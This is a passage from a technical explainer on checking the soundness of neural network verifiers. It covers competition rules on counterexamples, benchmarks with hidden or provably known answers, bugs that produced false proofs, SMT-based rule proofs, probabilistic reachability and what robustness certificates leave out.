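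Rounding also complicates the check of a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated the specification slightly, within a fixed tolerance. This could turn a true property into a false one, so that two tools with opposite answers could both be right. Since 2026, the submitted input has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software, and there are two ways to earn full points:

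- If the outputs meet the conditions for a counterexample exactly, the counterexample also refutes any proof of the same property.
- If they meet the conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, other tools' proofs stand.

For the example network at ε = 0.49999, the property is true because A leads B by at least 0.00002. A tool that submits (1, 0.00001) as a counterexample is wrong by only 0.00002, so it still earns full points, as does a tool that proves the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their own run of the network involves rounding, so borderline cases can still depend on details of the software.

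### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Researchers catch such errors by constructing problems whose answers they know in advance. One competition benchmark translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as the proof of NP-completeness does. Half of the formulas have a solution. All of SuperSimple's incorrect results and CORA's only incorrect result came from this benchmark.

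SoundnessBench instead hides counterexamples in trained networks. Zhou and colleagues choose a random point near the edge of the input region and train the network to misclassify it by a tiny margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. These goals conflict, because learning to resist a new attack can undo what the network learned about earlier ones. Each training step therefore uses the attacks from the last 300 passes through the data.

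They then attack each network with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and with the AutoAttack ensemble, and keep only the counterexamples that all these attacks miss. This leaves 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In two networks that they measured, changing each input by less than 0.001 was typically enough to restore the correct prediction, which helps explain why attacks miss these points. The benchmark also includes ordinary instances, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

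Three well-known verifiers gave false proofs in the test. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten false properties of two networks with average pooling. Both use the library auto_LiRPA, which returned wrong bounds without warning when pooling blocks overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on transformers and a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspect the interaction with an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but they could still be unsound on other networks.

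VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, has adopted SoundnessBench. Every instance in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) treats any reported proof as a likely bug. The 2026 version apparently also contains true properties, since five tools each received credit for 14 proofs.

In May 2026, Troxell and colleagues introduced a benchmark of 225 properties that are provably true. They use nine constructions, each with its own mathematical argument for robustness. These are three examples:

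- **Exact distance.** A solver computes the exact distance r to the nearest boundary, and the benchmark uses a slightly smaller ε. For the example network, r is 0.5, and ε = 0.999·r leaves a margin of only 0.001.
- **Paired neurons.** The difference ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s) is never negative, because both neurons receive the same s. For s in [−1, 1], a verifier that bounds the two neurons separately with intervals gets a lower bound of −1.
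- **Constant input.** The first layers give the same output for every input in the region. The rest of the network can then be as large as the designer likes without affecting robustness.

With ten minutes per property and no GPU, α,β-CROWN correctly solved 193 of the 225 properties, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 105. Some properties went unsolved because a tool did not support the network's layer types. Several verifiers also wrongly reported true properties as false, mostly because of numerical tolerances, for example on properties set at 0.999 times the exact distance.

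False proofs cannot be found with a benchmark that contains only true properties, so Troxell and colleagues also tested values of ε just above the exact distance, where the property is false. They found the bug mentioned earlier, in which a verifier returned only the verdict for the last wrong class. Its developers have fixed it.

### Proving the rules and checking each proof

Tests can find errors but cannot show that none remain. A stronger remedy is to prove that a verifier's rules are sound. Singh and colleagues automate such proofs with ProveSound, a 2025 system. A developer writes the rules in a small language, which can express DeepPoly in 20 lines. ProveSound then translates each rule's soundness into a query for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions has a solution.

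For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, the question is whether any numbers l < 0 < u, and any h between l and u, satisfy

ReLU(h) > u·(h − l)/(u − l)

No valid values of l, u and h put the ReLU's output above the line, so the rule is sound for every unstable ReLU in every network. If the developer had left out the l in the numerator and written u·h/(u − l), the solver could have returned l = −1, u = 1 and h = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1 but the line's upper bound is only 0.5.

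Rules that substitute formulas backwards are harder to check, because the formulas can involve neurons anywhere in the network. ProveSound represents only the part of a network that a rule uses, with symbols in place of specific weights and bounds. Singh and colleagues report that the resulting proofs hold for networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters per layer.

ProveSound checks the mathematics, not the program that carries it out. Libraries such as auto_LiRPA are too large and complex for this approach, so a correct rule can still have a faulty implementation. The rules also use exact real numbers, so the check doesn't cover rounding errors. Other researchers are working on both problems. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a formally verified robustness certifier and a sound verifier for floating-point networks based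 on mixed-integer programming.

Another remedy is for the verifier to output, with each verdict, a proof that a separate and much simpler program can check. For the example network at ε = 0.45, the proof could list the two cases from branch and bound, x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≤ x2, with the formula that bounds the margin in each. The checker confirms that the algebra is correct and that the cases cover the whole region. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. A bug in the verifier then cannot lead to a false certificate unless the checker also has a bug.

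These proofs can be enormous. A checkable version of the drone-controller proof described earlier would have to account for all 1.1 billion of its subproblems. Most computer scientists would also expect some true properties to have no short proof, because finding counterexamples is NP-complete.

Zhou and colleagues note that each proof-producing verifier is tied to a particular base verifier, so it cannot check most other tools. Research on proof production is growing, including work by NeuralSAT's developers, but Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

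### Reachable sets with a stated probability

Some methods called reachability analysis give only a statistical guarantee. They compute a probabilistic reachable set, which contains the output with at least a stated probability when the input is drawn from a chosen distribution over the region, whereas a deterministic reachable set contains the output for every input in the region (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*).

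Their method uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that turns a sample into a range with guaranteed coverage. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on a random sample of inputs, and record the average and the spread of each output.
2. Run it on m new random inputs. Score each result by its largest distance from the average in any output, measured relative to that output's spread.
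3. Sort the scores and choose one near the top as the limit. The box of all outputs with scores up to this limit is the reachable set.

For example, with 8,000 new inputs and the second-highest score as the limit, one can be 99.7% confident that the box covers at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way. The confidence is below 100% because the sample may be unrepresentative.

This works for any architecture because it only requires running the network. Hashemi and colleagues apply it to networks that label every pixel of an image. Separate guarantees for each pixel would be nearly useless because the possible errors add up. For 10,000 pixels with an error probability of 0.01% each, the total is 100%. A single score for all outputs avoids this. The box becomes looser as the number of outputs grows. Hashemi and colleagues use principal component analysis to reduce this effect.

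Counterexamples can exist even when a guarantee covers 99.9% of inputs. For the example network at ε = 0.5004, B scores at least as high as A on only 0.04% of the square, so at least 99.9% of uniformly drawn inputs get the prediction A. But an attacker can choose (1, −0.0003), which the network classifies as B. A statistical guarantee is useful when disturbances are random and their distribution is known, but it cannot replace a certificate when an attacker chooses the input.

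For larger networks, ViTaX uses CP-Star, a conformal method of this kind, so its results there do not prove that the target class can never score higher than the original class.

### What a sound certificate leaves out

Even a correct deterministic certificate applies only to inputs in its region. Many ordinary changes to a picture move it outside any small box around the original. For instance, shifting a picture of a black-and-white grid by one pixel changes some pixels from black to white, although the picture looks almost the same.

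Some competition benchmarks are therefore meant to describe more realistic changes. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, covers a camera moving forwards or backwards, or turning about a vertical axis. It uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to compute what the camera would see during the movement. The lowest and highest values of each pixel then define a box with 5,376 dimensions. The real pictures lie along a single curve in this box, so a verifier may fail because of pictures that no camera movement could produce.

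The box also leaves out sideways movement, changes in lighting and people walking through the room. Each certificate covers such small movements that covering a turn of one degree would take about 2,000 certificates. The guarantee depends on how accurately the scan represents the room.

A benchmark of shifted digit images uses a generative network to produce sheared versions of a digit. The verifier checks a range of settings for this network, so the certificate covers only images that the generative network can produce.

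The safeNLP benchmark contains two sentence classifiers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. Variants of each sentence were made by changing its characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into a vector, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the variants of a sentence.

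A rephrasing that the designers did not generate may fall outside this box. The box also contains vectors that correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning. The counterexamples that verifiers find are vectors too, and may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs cover only the small classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, not Sentence-BERT.

A certificate of stability also does not show that the prediction is correct. If every input in the square around (1, 0.5) truly belonged to class C, the certificate at ε = 0.45 would prove that the example network misclassifies all of them. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but computing it requires the true labels. The true label of a new input is usually unknown when a network is in use, so a certificate can show only that similar inputs would get the same answer.
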